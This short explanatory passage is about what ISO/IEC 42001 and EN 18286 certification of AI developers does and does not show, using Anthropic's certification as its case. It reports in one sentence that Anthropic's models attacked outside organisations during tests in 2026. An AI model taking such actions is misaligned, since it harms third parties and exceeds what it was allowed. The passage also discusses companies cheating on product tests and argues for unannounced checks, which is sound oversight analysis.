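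Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and in 2026 its models attacked outside organisations during tests. The certifier didn't necessarily make a mistake, because the certificate concerns procedures and may not have covered those tests. Good procedures can also help after an accident by giving investigators records to work from. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence of how Claude would behave would have misunderstood it. Companies can also cheat on product tests, as Volkswagen did, so certifiers need to make unannounced checks on the systems that customers actually use. EN 18286 will have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001 until the standards on accuracy and robustness are finished and set numerical thresholds that a system can fail to meet.
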